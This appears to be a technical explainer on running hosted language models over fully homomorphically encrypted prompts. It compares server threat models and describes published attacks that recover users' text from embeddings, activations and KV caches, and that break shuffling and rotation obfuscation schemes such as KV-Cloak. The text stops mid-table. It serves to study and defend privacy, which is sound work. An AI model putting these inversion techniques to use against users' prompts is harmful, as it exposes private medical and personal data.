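# Hosted language models on encrypted prompts: what fully homomorphic encryption protects from curious and compromised servers

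## The client, the server and the kinds of server compromise

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer calculate on data it cannot read. A hosted language model runs on a company's servers and answers questions that people send over the internet. With FHE, a person could send an encrypted question, have the company's model work out the answer, and decrypt that answer on their own device, without the company ever holding either text in readable form. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counted 20 systems that run language models on encrypted prompts. The largest of those models has 8 billion parameters, and encrypted inference takes roughly ten thousand times as long as ordinary inference.

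FHE protects users much better against an employee who reads customers' chats or a thief with a copy of the server's memory than against an intruder who has replaced the server's software. Here, the *client* is the user's device or organisation, which holds the prompt and receives the answer. The *server* is the set of machines that hold the model's weights (its learned numbers) and do the computing.

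### An ordinary request

Providers already encrypt data in transit and in storage. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists TLS 1.2 or higher, the protocol that secures ordinary web connections, and the AES-256 cipher for stored files. Neither protects the prompt while the model runs. The server decrypts the text before passing it to the model, because the model is a long series of additions and multiplications on ordinary numbers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the company's hardened service for AI requests, treats a large model's need for unencrypted access to the request as a fixed constraint, which rules out the end-to-end encryption that a service like iMessage uses. FHE is an attempt to run the model without that access.

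Suppose a patient types "Can I take ibuprofen with failing kidneys?" into a service that runs Llama-3-8B, an openly available model that several of the encrypted-inference papers use as their test case. Software first splits the question into, say, ten tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Each token's number identifies a row in a large table. That row is the token's *embedding*, the vector that represents it at the model's input. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) gives Llama-3-8B's vocabulary as 128,256 tokens and its vectors as 4,096 numbers each, so the patient's question enters the model as 40,960 numbers.

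Those numbers then pass through 32 layers. In each one the model multiplies every vector by weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, and combines them by the operation known as attention:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{Softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how relevant each token is to each other token, softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the result is a weighted mixture of the values. A second block, the feed-forward network, then transforms each position separately. The intermediate vectors are called *activations*. They are not readable as text, but the model computes all of them from the prompt.

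After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into 128,256 scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The server picks the token with the highest score or draws one at random, favouring high scores. The chosen token's embedding joins the context, and the model runs again to produce the next token. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier positions, the server stores them in a KV cache. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into *prefill*, which handles the whole prompt at once, and *decoding*, which adds one token at a time. Anyone who can read the server's memory midway through an answer can therefore read the question, its embeddings, the activations stored so far and the first half of the reply.

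### The same request in ciphertext

Drean, Jepsen and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks*, give the usual definition of an FHE scheme as four algorithms. Gen produces a secret key and a public one. Enc turns data $x$ into a ciphertext. Eval takes a ciphertext and a function $f$ and produces a new ciphertext, and Dec uses the secret key to open it. What makes the scheme homomorphic is that, with high probability,

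$$\mathrm{Dec}_{sk}\big(\mathrm{Eval}_{pk}(\mathrm{Enc}(x),\,f)\big)=f(x).$$

The client runs Gen, Enc and Dec. The server runs only Eval, which requires some public key material but not the secret key.

Language-model systems mostly use CKKS, a scheme named after Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song that encrypts whole vectors of real numbers and computes on them approximately. In Kanpak and Unat's configuration, one ciphertext holds up to 16,384 numbers, so the patient's question would fit in a handful of ciphertexts. CKKS offers three operations: adding, multiplying, and rotating the numbers within a vector. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi explain in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) that every computation in the model must be built from these three. Matrix products are easy to build this way, but softmax involves exponentials and division, so developers replace it with polynomials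 that approximate it over the expected range of inputs. Each ciphertext also allows only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server must refresh it with a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

The patient's device, the client, splits the question into tokens, looks up their embeddings and encrypts them before sending anything to the server. The server multiplies these ciphertexts by its unencrypted weights, and the activations it produces, including the KV cache, are also ciphertexts, as are the logits. In most existing systems, the client must decrypt the logits for each token of the answer, choose the token and send back its encrypted embedding. In Kanpak and Unat's system, the server chooses each token under encryption and fetches its embedding without learning which token it chose, so the client can go offline until the answer is ready.

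Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice*, say the goal is for only the client to be able to read the prompt and the completion. A developer of Google's FHE compiler writes in Math ∩ Programming's *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (2026) that the computer running the program never gets "even a single bit of information" about the data, as long as nobody has broken the cryptography. That holds for the encrypted numbers, but the server can still observe other things, such as how many ciphertexts there are and when requests arrive. The designers of these systems also generally treat the length of the prompt as public.

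### Three kinds of server

An *honest-but-curious* (or semi-honest) server runs the agreed computation, but its operator tries to learn the prompt from everything that passes through it. The obvious example is an employee who has access to conversations and little regard for other people's privacy. Some access of this kind is routine. Smith (2025) quotes a statement from Meta that contractors on AI personalisation projects may see "certain personal information" in the course of their work. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026), a study of chatbot providers, found that users typically cannot tell who may open their conversations or under what safeguards. Prompts can also be exposed without bad intent. Apple gives the example of a load balancer, a machine that distributes incoming traffic, that logs thousands of user requests wholesale while engineers are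 troubleshooting.

In a *read-only breach*, an outsider copies the server's memory, disks and logs but changes nothing. A flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machines, allowed something close to this. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482*, an attacker could submit a specially built model file that made the program read past the end of its allotted memory and copy what it found into a new model file. The attacker could then send that file to their own registry. The copied data could include system prompts, users' conversations and API keys (the passwords that programs use with one another). *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the advisory from Cyera, which found the flaw, estimates that about 300,000 servers were exposed and reports that the attack took three requests and no login. If those servers had been working on FHE ciphertexts, the conversations would have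 leaked only as ciphertexts. The API keys would still have leaked as before, and an attacker with a working key may soon be able to do more than read data.

A *malicious* server may run a different computation or return arbitrary output. Apple notes that ransomware gangs routinely target administrators' credentials. An intruder with those credentials could replace the inference program with, for example, a smaller model, the right model with a hidden instruction added, or code that ignores the prompt. A provider that secretly substituted a cheaper model would also be malicious in this sense. The client would have trouble noticing because, according to Apple, user devices have no widely deployed way to confirm that a cloud service is running the software its provider claims.

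FHE does not help with that, because the equation above holds for whatever function the server evaluates. If the client expects $f$ and the server runs $g$, decryption still succeeds and the client gets $g(x)$.

### Confidentiality, correctness and availability

The word "secure" can suggest three separate properties. *Confidentiality* means that only the client can read the prompt, the activations and the answer. *Correctness* means that the answer is the one the agreed model would have given to that prompt. *Availability* means that the client receives an answer.

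Correctness has a narrower meaning in cryptography. Drean and colleagues call an FHE scheme correct if any *honest* computation decrypts to the expected result. This property of the encryption does not guarantee that the server is honest. With CKKS, even an honest computation gives an approximate result. Kanpak and Unat compared the tokens from their encrypted runs with those of the unencrypted model. All 24 matched on one prompt, all 16 on another, and only 5 of 8 on a third. No one had tampered with these runs, but errors from the approximate arithmetic can change which token is chosen.

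The table shows what FHE promises by itself, without any further measures.

| Server | Confidentiality | Correctness | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious | Yes | Yes, within approximation error | No |
| Read-only breach | Yes | Yes, within approximation error | No |
| Malicious | Only while the server learns nothing about what the client decrypts | No | No |

The first two rows match because, if everything the server receives reveals nothing about the prompt, a stolen copy of some of it reveals nothing either. The "yes" under correctness depends as much on how these two servers are defined as on the encryption, since both still run the agreed program.

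Confidentiality against a malicious server is conditional because the client's reactions can leak information about the key. The server gets the same ciphertexts as an honest one, and running a different program on them does not make them readable. But it can send back a deliberately malformed ciphertext and watch whether the client complains, retries or carries on. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi, 2023) reports practical key-recovery attacks of this type against all the major FHE schemes. Confidentiality therefore depends partly on correctness, since a server that is free to return wrong results may be able to use them to find the key.

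### What the published systems assume

Most of the language-model systems are built for the first row of the table. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Themis, which runs Llama-3-8B on encrypted prompts. The paper assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but may use ciphertexts, evaluation keys and any public information to infer the prompt. It excludes servers that deviate from the protocol, denial of service, leakage through access patterns, and side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing or power use. Themis does not protect the model's weights, which the paper treats as public.

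*Cachemir* (Yu and colleagues) differs slightly in assuming that both the client and the server are semi-honest. It aims to keep the prompt secret from the server and the proprietary weights secret from the client. The two papers take the same position on a server that cheats. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is more explicit than either. It states that FHE does not by itself guarantee the integrity of the computation, and it puts a server that returns incorrect results outside its scope.

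Viand and colleagues found that virtually all FHE schemes and applications make the same assumption. They think it can be reasonable, for example where a company uses FHE to satisfy a privacy regulation, or where institutions that already trust one another pool their data. But they object that a third party can break into a server even if its owner is trustworthy. This objection is strong for hosted language models, since fear of a break-in is one of the main reasons a client would want encryption.

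A security proof made under this assumption cannot be stretched to cover wrong answers, and Kanpak and Unat's proof shows why. They begin by listing the server's *view*: its own weights, its random numbers, the public and evaluation keys, and the encrypted prompt. Then they describe a simulator, a program that never receives the prompt. It generates fresh keys, encrypts nothing but zeros, and outputs a counterfeit view. If no feasible test can tell the real view from the counterfeit, the real one cannot contain anything useful about the prompt. To show this they swap the real ciphertexts for encryptions of zero one at a time. Each swap improves a test's chances by at most $\mathrm{Adv}$, the success of the best feasible attack on a single ciphertext, so for a prompt that takes up $c$ ciphertexts

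$$\big|\Pr[D(\text{real})=1]-\Pr[D(\text{simulated})=1]\big|\;\le\; c\cdot \mathrm{Adv},$$

where $D$ is any test that outputs 1 when it judges a view to be real. The later ciphertexts, all the activations and the encrypted answer, add nothing to the bound, because anyone with the view could compute them.

Both terms on the left concern what reaches the server, and the inequality includes nothing about what the server sends back. Kanpak and Unat say that their theorem "does not cover integrity", and that a server that departs from the program may return arbitrary ciphertexts without the client being able to detect it. Their server also holds the client's public key, so it can encrypt messages of its own. It could discard the patient's question unread and send back an encryption of the word "Yes". The patient's device would decrypt that normally, the question would still be secret, and the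 proof would still hold.

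## How a server recovers text from unencrypted embeddings and activations

*Split inference* avoids the slowness of FHE but doesn't keep the prompt private, because the server can work out the text from the unencrypted numbers it receives. The client runs the embedding step, and sometimes the first few layers, and the server does the rest. The patient's device, for example, would look up the embeddings of the question and send those instead of the text, and the server would run the model at full speed.

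### Matching rows in a table

Anyone can download Llama-3-8B's embedding table (128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 525 million in all), and a server that runs the model has it anyway. To turn a vector $e$ back into a token, the server finds the closest row:

$$\hat{t}=\arg\min_{v}\,\lVert e-E_v\rVert,$$

where $E_v$ is the row for token $v$. Take an invented table with three tokens and three numbers per row:

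| Token | Row |
|---|---|
| kidneys | (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) |
| liver | (0.3, −0.4, 0.6) |
| failing | (−0.7, 0.1, 0.2) |

If the client sends (0.2, −0.5, 0.1), the distance to "kidneys" is exactly zero and the search ends. With some noise added, the client might send (0.22, −0.47, 0.12) instead. The distances are then 0.04, 0.49 and 1.09, so "kidneys" is still the closest match. The vectors in real tables have many more dimensions, and such vectors tend to be nearly perpendicular to one another, as *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) points out. Real tables therefore tolerate noise well.

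To recover the patient's ten tokens from their input embeddings, the server can compare each embedding with every row of the public embedding table, which takes about five billion multiplications. Running the model on those tokens takes more than ten times as many, so decoding the embeddings adds little to the server's normal work.

### One vector for a whole text

Search systems often use a separate embedding model that turns an entire passage into a single vector. Companies store these vectors in databases, sometimes believing that the text can't be reconstructed from them. Row matching fails on these vectors because no table lists every possible passage. Llama's vocabulary allows about $10^{51}$ texts of just ten tokens.

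*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes Vec2Text, a program that recovers text from an embedding by repeated guessing. It proposes a text, submits it to the embedding model, compares the resulting vector with the stolen one, and revises its guess. The attacker has to be able to query the embedding model but doesn't need its weights. With 50 rounds of correction and several candidate texts kept at each round, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from an open model called GTR-base. For OpenAI's ada-002, the rate was 60.9% at about 32 tokens and 8.0% at about 81. An inexact reconstruction can still be damaging. On clinical notes into which researchers had inserted fake names, Vec2Text reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly but recovered 89% of the full names.

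Text can also be recovered from the embeddings of newer commercial models. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) ran Vec2Text against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small on texts of 60 to 80 characters. They recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring capitalization. They allowed only five rounds and one candidate at a time, so these rates are not comparable with the 92%. Stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may also have made the health questions easier to recover. Training the attack took about 61 hours on five graphics processors, but an attacker only has to do it once per embedding model. The method in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) does not need this training, although it recovers the key meaning and not necessarily the wording.

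### Activations from deeper layers

A server that hosts a language model is better placed than these attackers because it has one vector for every token at every layer. A client might still hope that the deeper layers blend and discard so much information that the original words can't be recovered.

They aren't, according to a theorem in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025). A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem covers standard models of the GPT type with randomly chosen starting weights and any finite number of ordinary training steps. With probability one, any two different prompts $s$ and $s'$ give different vectors at the last position. For the proof, the authors fix the two prompts and treat the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights $\theta$:

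$$h(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2.$$

This function is real-analytic, meaning very smooth, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The paper constructs one setting of the weights for which $h$ is not zero, which rules out the first possibility. Random weights therefore have zero probability of falling in that set, and the paper shows that training does not move them into it. A comparison of about five billion pairs of prompts on six real models also found no two prompts with the same vector.

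The server can recover text from activations because it can compute them for any text it chooses and check its guesses one token at a time. Injectivity alone would not be enough, since any cipher must be injective under a fixed key to be decryptable. In these models, the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The server tries every possible first token until one reproduces the first vector, keeps that token, then does the same for the second, and so on. For the patient's question, this takes at most $10\times128{,}256$ attempts, about 1.3 million, instead of $10^{51}$.

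Nikolaou and colleagues' version of this search, SIPIT, uses gradients to choose promising candidates. On a compressed Llama-3.1-8B, it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token and took nine minutes per prompt on average. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), first circulated as *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, applies the same idea but uses a language model to rank the candidates by plausibility. This cut the work to about 100 attempts per token and two minutes for a 50-token prompt. The attack also accepts near matches, because graphics processors round slightly differently from one run to the next. Its few failures mostly involved odd formatting or accidental repetitions such as "the price price was high".

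Both searches need the vectors at every position. The theorem implies that the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that vector to future work. This limit doesn't protect the client in split inference, because the server needs the vectors at every position to run the model.

Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, attack split inference by solving for all the tokens together. They start from random embeddings, run them through the client's layers, and adjust them over 2,000 steps until the output matches what the client sent. Then they look up the nearest rows in the embedding table. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much cruder attack, in which a small network trained on roughly 900 examples recovered about 59% of tokens when the client ran the first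 two layers. The test set was small and the figure varied by ten percentage points between runs, but the system's own designers ran the test, and they used a weak attack.

### Stored keys and values

In a read-only breach, an attacker would most likely get activations by copying the KV cache. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, report that services almost always store the cache and move it between machines unencrypted, because it can run to many gigabytes and encrypting it would slow the service down.

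In older models, an attacker can recover a layer's input by inverting a matrix. The model computes a value vector by multiplying an input $x$ by a known matrix, $v=xW_v^{\top}$, and if that matrix is square and invertible, $x=v(W_v^{\top})^{-1}$. In the first layer, this leads back to the embedding. Llama 3 and most newer models use keys and values shorter than the embedding, so the matrix usually has no inverse. For these models, Luo and colleagues instead guess tokens and compare caches, which works with the cache of any single layer. The attacker needs the right weights, which the service's operator already has. Using LLaMA-7B's weights on a cache from LLaMA-2-7B produced gibberish, while having only the base version of a fine-tuned model gave partial results.

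In a simpler attack, they appended the instruction "Repeat the previous content" to a stolen cache and let the model continue. This recovered the gist of the conversation more often than its wording.

Some newer models replace part of the cache with a *recurrent state*, a running summary of fixed size. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an attacker who sees a random 0.149% of that state in a Granite model. The attacker correctly identified a private condition from the person's conversation in 68.8% of cases in one run and 82.8% in another, while guessing would be correct in 25%.

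The main experiments on activations and caches compare as follows. In all of them the attacker had the model's weights.

| Experiment | What the attacker saw | Model | Prompt length | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Activations of one layer | GPT-2 Small | 20 tokens | 100% of 100 |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Activations of one layer | Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 10 tokens | 100% of 50 |
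| Thomas and colleagues | Activations of one layer, from layer 1 to 26 | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B | Up to 50 tokens | 99.7–100% of 1,000 |
| Fan and Wang | Activations sent by the client | Qwen3 (0.6B–30B), Falcon3 (1B–10B) | 36 or 112 tokens on average | Not given; 92–100% of tokens |
| Luo and colleagues | Cache of one layer, after test runs on known prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Real chats of varying length | Not given; overlap score 0.994 out of 1 |

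The prompts in the exact-recovery tests are short, but Thomas and colleagues also tried a few prompts of more than 200 tokens and recovered nearly every one perfectly. The search proceeds token by token, so longer prompts mainly increase the search time.

### Secret shuffles

Encrypted inference is so slow that several groups have looked for faster ways to disguise the data instead. The simplest is to shuffle the numbers in each vector. A vector of 4,096 numbers has more than $10^{13{,}000}$ possible orders, and *PermLLM* (2024), a system that shows shuffled activations to one of the parties, relies on there being so many. The paper concedes that shuffling has no information-theoretic security but calls it "secure in the practical sense".

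The attacker can identify a token without finding the original order of the numbers in its vector. Suppose the server receives the "kidneys" row from the small table as (−0.5, 0.1, 0.2). It sorts those numbers, sorts every row of the table, and finds the row that matches. Thomas and colleagues made only this change to their search. Shuffling the positions of the tokens as well hardly helps, because one vector depends only on the first token, another only on the first two, and so on, which reveals the original sequence. With both kinds of shuffling, the researchers still recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of prompts perfectly. They conclude that PermLLM and two similar schemes, STIP and Centaur, are insecure.

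STIP and Centaur support their privacy claims with distance correlation, a statistic that measures how strongly two sets of numbers depend on each other, but a low distance correlation doesn't guarantee that an attacker can't recover the text. Their argument is that a vector that has gone through a random linear map and a shuffle reveals very little because, on average, its distance correlation with the original is no higher than that of a single number computed from the original. But a single number can reveal a lot, since 17 bits are enough to tell 128,256 tokens apart. Thomas and colleagues also construct cases in which the pair with the *lower* distance correlation is the one an attacker can reconstruct. The argument also treats each token separately, while their attack exploits the way attention links tokens.

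One variant, shuffling combined with a little random noise, withstood their tests. It cut the overlap between reconstructed and original text to 0.07 on Gemma-2-2B, with no measurable loss in the model's performance. Noise alone left the overlap at 0.93. The authors warn that a better attack might defeat the combination too.

### Secret rotations

Yukhimchuk and colleagues multiply each embedding by a secret orthogonal matrix $U$, which rotates (and perhaps reflects) the embedding space. The client transforms the model's weights to match, so the server can run the model on the rotated embeddings without seeing the originals. In tests on fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B models, the correct token was among the attacker's ten best guesses over 35% of the time without rotation and at most 1.3% of the time with it.

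A rotation preserves lengths and angles, since

$$(Ux)^{\top}(Uy)=x^{\top}U^{\top}Uy=x^{\top}y.$$

The "kidneys" row has length 0.55 before and after rotation. A server with the original table could identify tokens by the lengths of their rows, so the client has to fine-tune the table and keep the new version private. The server can still see which tokens repeat and how strongly each attends to the others. The paper states that its scheme is not cryptographic and that an attacker who knows some of the plaintext may do better. An attacker with the original embeddings of 4,096 linearly independent tokens and their rotated versions can find $U$ with ordinary linear algebra.

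KV-Cloak, which Luo and colleagues designed to protect the cache, combines secret mixing with shuffling. It turns a block of $b$ value vectors $V$ into

$$C=SP(VM+A).$$

$M$ and $S$ are secret matrices that mix the columns and rows, $A$ adds a secret marker to one row, and $P$ applies a new shuffle to the rows of each block. A block of 16 tokens has $16!$ possible shuffles, about 21 trillion. Luo and colleagues tested their own attacks and recovered only noise.

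In November 2026, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, broke it with a prompt that repeats one token. All the rows of $V$ are then identical, shuffling them changes nothing, and only the marker moves. The 21 trillion possibilities shrink to 16. Subtracting one disguised block from another cancels the identical rows and leaves

$$C_i-C_j=(s_i-s_j)a^{\top},$$

where $a$ is the marker and $s_i$ and $s_j$ are columns of $S$. From such differences, plus the known embedding of the repeated token, the attacker can work out the secrets and use them on other people's blocks. On 3,000 real prompts, Yi and colleagues recovered every token in each block, though not the order, which they then estimated with a language model. The attack works only while KV-Cloak reuses its secrets between the attacker's requests and the victim's, and they did not measure how often real services would.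 An operator could stage it without breaking any rule of the protocol, simply by becoming a customer.

### Equivariant encryption and what a security proof adds

The name "equivariant encryption" suggests something closer to FHE. Buban, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Encrypted Large Model Inference*, define it by a similar equation, $\mathrm{decrypt}(F(\mathrm{encrypt}(p)))=F(p)$, for the operations a model uses. They claim "complete server blindness" with almost no overhead, and their Llama 3.1-8B ran between 0.5% faster and 9% slower than the ordinary model. Their threat analysis treats the disguise as a secret substitution of one token for another. They reason that an attacker would have to search through all the orderings of a vocabulary of up to 128,000 tokens. They list some attacks, including guesses based on token frequency, but give no results for any.

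There seems to be no published attack on this scheme, but the argument for its security is weak. A newspaper cryptogram, which swaps each letter for another, has about $4\times10^{26}$ possible keys, yet people solve it by hand because some letters, such as E, are much more common than others, such as Q. A fixed substitution of tokens leaves the same kind of frequency pattern.

AloePri, a more careful design from ByteDance, combines a secret token substitution with noise in the weights and further matrix transformations. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and derives upper bounds on how much information leaks. On a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, accuracy fell by at most 3.5%, and the attacks tested recovered fewer than 5% of tokens. Other attacks might recover more, since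 KV-Cloak had looked just as good against known attacks. The client also has to disguise the model before the server runs it, so a provider that keeps its weights secret could not offer AloePri.

Buban and colleagues list the security basis of their scheme as "large combinatorial space" and that of homomorphic encryption as "lattice / number theory". A large key space stops an attacker who tries keys one at a time, but none of the successful attacks above worked that way. The security of FHE schemes rests on a *reduction*, a proof that any efficient method of learning something from the ciphertexts could also be used to solve a lattice problem that mathematicians believe is infeasible. The proof covers sorting, frequency counts, specially chosen prompts and methods nobody has thought of yet. The protection can still fail if the lattice problem turns out to be easy or a programmer makes a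 mistake.

### The same vectors as ciphertexts

In nearly all the attacks in this section, the server makes a guess, computes the vector it would produce, and compares that with the vector it received. With FHE the server can still guess and compute, but it can't read the result of the comparison. Suppose the patient's device sends the "kidneys" row as a ciphertext. The server can subtract the "kidneys" row from it and get an encryption of (0, 0, 0), or subtract the "liver" row and get an encryption of (−0.1, −0.1, −0.5). Without the secret key, it can't tell which result is which. Encryption also uses fresh randomness each time, so two encryptions of the same token look unrelated, and the server can't count repetitions as it could with a rotation or a substitution.

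The same holds for the activations and the KV cache. An intruder who has the weights and a copy of every layer's encrypted cache still can't recover the text. The intruder could append "Repeat the previous content" to the patient's encrypted cache and run the model on it, but the output would be the patient's question encrypted under a key that only the patient's device holds.

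## The keys: who encrypts, who computes and who decrypts

The patient's device creates the secret key by picking a long list of small whole numbers at random. It uses the secret key to derive a *public key*, which lets anyone encrypt, and a much larger set of *evaluation keys*, which let the server compute on ciphertexts. The device sends the public and evaluation keys to the server and keeps the secret key.

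### Encrypting one number

CKKS works on polynomials with tens of thousands of coefficients. The toy version below is insecure, but it shows the steps using single numbers. All its arithmetic is modulo 100,003, so a number that reaches 100,003 wraps around to zero, as hours do on a clock.

Let the secret key be $s=7$. To encrypt 1.5, the client first *encodes* it, which means multiplying it by a scale, here 1,000, and rounding to a whole number, $m=1{,}500$. A larger scale would keep more decimal places. The client then picks a random number $a$ and a small random error $e$, and computes

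$$b=-a\cdot s+m+e \pmod{100{,}003}.$$

With $a=12{,}345$ and $e=3$, this is −86,415 + 1,500 + 3 = −84,912, which wraps around to 15,091. The ciphertext is the pair $(a,b)$ = (12,345, 15,091). To decrypt it, the client computes

$$b+a\cdot s=15{,}091+86{,}415=101{,}506\equiv 1{,}503$$

and divides by the scale to get 1.503.

Adding $a\cdot s$ cancels the term that hid the message, but the error stays. Cheon, Kim and colleagues, in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*, the paper that introduced CKKS, deliberately leave it in and treat it like the rounding errors that computers make with decimal numbers anyway. If the client encrypts 2.0 in the same way and the server adds the two ciphertexts, the numbers are:

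| Message | $a$ | Error | $b$ | Decrypts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12,345 | 3 | 15,091 | 1.503 |
| 2.0 | 54,321 | −2 | 21,763 | 1.998 |
| Sum | 66,666 | 1 | 36,854 | 3.501 |

The server gets the last row by adding the two values of $a$ and, separately, the two values of $b$. It doesn't need $s$ for that.

The error protects the key $s$. Without it, anyone who knew that the first message was 1.5 could find $s$ by solving one equation with one unknown. Because of the error, they learn from each ciphertext only that $s$ *nearly* satisfies an equation. The toy scheme is still insecure, because a computer can try all 100,003 possible keys almost instantly. If the messages are known to lie between −10 and 10, a wrong key gives a result in that range for about one ciphertext in five, so testing the keys on ten ciphertexts would almost always leave only the right one.

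### Vectors and the Ring-LWE assumption

In real CKKS, the formulas are the same, but $s$, $a$, $b$, $m$ and $e$ are polynomials of degree less than $N$, where $N$ is a power of two such as 65,536. When the client multiplies two polynomials, it replaces $X^N$ with −1 wherever it appears, so the product also has $N$ coefficients. It also reduces each coefficient modulo a very large number $q$.

One such polynomial encodes $N/2$ numbers. The client finds the polynomial that takes those numbers as its values at $N/2$ fixed points, multiplies it by the scale and rounds the coefficients. For $N=4$, the fixed points are the complex numbers $(1+i)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1+i)/\sqrt2$. At a scale of 1,000, the vector (1.5, 2.0) becomes

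$$m(X)=1750-177X+177X^3.$$

Evaluating this at the two points and dividing by 1,000 gives 1.4997 and 2.0003. Multiplying two polynomials multiplies their values at every point, so a single ciphertext multiplication multiplies two vectors, number by number.

The security of this encryption depends on the *ring learning with errors* problem, or Ring-LWE. The problem is to tell whether many pairs of polynomials are all completely random or all have the form $(a,\,a\cdot s+e)$, with the same secret $s$ and a fresh random $a$ and small $e$ for each pair. The Ring-LWE assumption is that no feasible program does noticeably better than guessing.

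A program that could distinguish encryptions of "kidneys" from encryptions of "liver" 60% of the time could be used to solve Ring-LWE. Given a pair of unknown type, we could toss a coin to choose one of the two encoded words, add that word to the second half of the pair, and run the program on the result to guess the word. If the pair was random, the sum is also random and the program can be right only half the time. If it was a Ring-LWE pair, the result is a genuine ciphertext (apart from the sign of $a$, which makes no difference) and the program is right 60% of the time. With enough repetitions, the success rate would reveal which kind of pair it was.

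*Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption*, by Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues, summarises the evidence that Ring-LWE is hard. Solving it is at least as hard as solving certain lattice problems in their most difficult cases, and nobody knows how to exploit the extra structure that polynomials bring. Kun notes in *frequently asked questions about fhe* that FHE depends on the same hardness assumptions as most of the encryption methods that NIST, the US standards institute, has chosen to withstand quantum computers. He also concedes that these problems are newer than those behind older cryptography, and that the only solid evidence that they are hard is that many smart people have failed to break them.

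The public key is simply an encryption of zero, $(a,\,b)$ with $b=-a\cdot s+e$. To encrypt $m$ without knowing $s$, a device multiplies both halves by a random small polynomial $v$, then adds the message and fresh errors $e_0$ and $e_1$. The result decrypts to

$$m+v\cdot e+e_0+e_1\cdot s,$$

which is $m$ plus a small error. The public key cannot undo this, so a device can encrypt prompts without being able to decrypt anything.

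### What the evaluation keys contain

The server needs no special key to add ciphertexts or to multiply one by the model's unencrypted weights. It does need one to multiply two ciphertexts, as attention requires when it combines encrypted queries with encrypted keys. Multiplying out the two decryption formulas gives

$$(b_1+a_1s)(b_2+a_2s)=\underbrace{b_1b_2}_{d_0}+\underbrace{(a_1b_2+a_2b_1)}_{d_1}\,s+\underbrace{a_1a_2}_{d_2}\,s^2.$$

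The server can compute $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$, but the ciphertext now has three parts and would grow with every further multiplication. A *relinearisation key* brings it back to two. In Cheon and colleagues' construction, this key is a pair $(a',b')$ with

$$b'=-a's+e'+P s^2 \pmod{P q},$$

where $P$ is another large number. It is an encryption of $s^2$, scaled up by $P$. The server multiplies the key by $d_2$, divides by $P$, rounds, and adds the result to $d_1$ and $d_0$. The new two-part ciphertext decrypts to the right product plus an error of about $d_2e'/P$, which a large $P$ keeps small.

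Multiplication also squares the scale. In the toy example, 1,503 × 1,998 is about three million, thirty times the modulus, so the product would wrap around and decrypt to nonsense. Real CKKS starts with a modulus large enough to hold the product. The server then divides the ciphertext by the scale. This step, called rescaling, also shrinks the modulus, so after enough multiplications the modulus is too small for another.

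*Rotation keys* let the server rearrange the numbers within a vector. Replacing $X$ with a suitable power $X^k$ throughout a ciphertext rearranges the encoded numbers, but it also changes the key needed for decryption from $s$ to $s(X^k)$. The rotation key is an encryption of $s(X^k)$ under $s$, and the server uses it to convert the ciphertext back to the original key. Each rotation distance needs its own key. The client can send fewer keys if the server builds long rotations out of several short ones, but this takes more computation.

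Bootstrapping restores a used-up modulus. In the toy example, the first ciphertext gave 101,506 before wrapping, which is 1,503 plus one full turn of 100,003. If the server declares a much larger modulus, nothing wraps and the ciphertext decrypts to 101,506. The second ciphertext would contain four extra turns. The server has to remove these turns without seeing how many there are, so it evaluates a polynomial that approximates a sine wave. A sine wave repeats after each full turn and is nearly a straight line close to zero, so it returns roughly the original message. These steps consist of multiplications and rotations, so the *bootstrapping keys* are mostly a relinearisation key and additional rotation keys.

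| Key | What it encrypts | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | Zero | Encrypting new messages |
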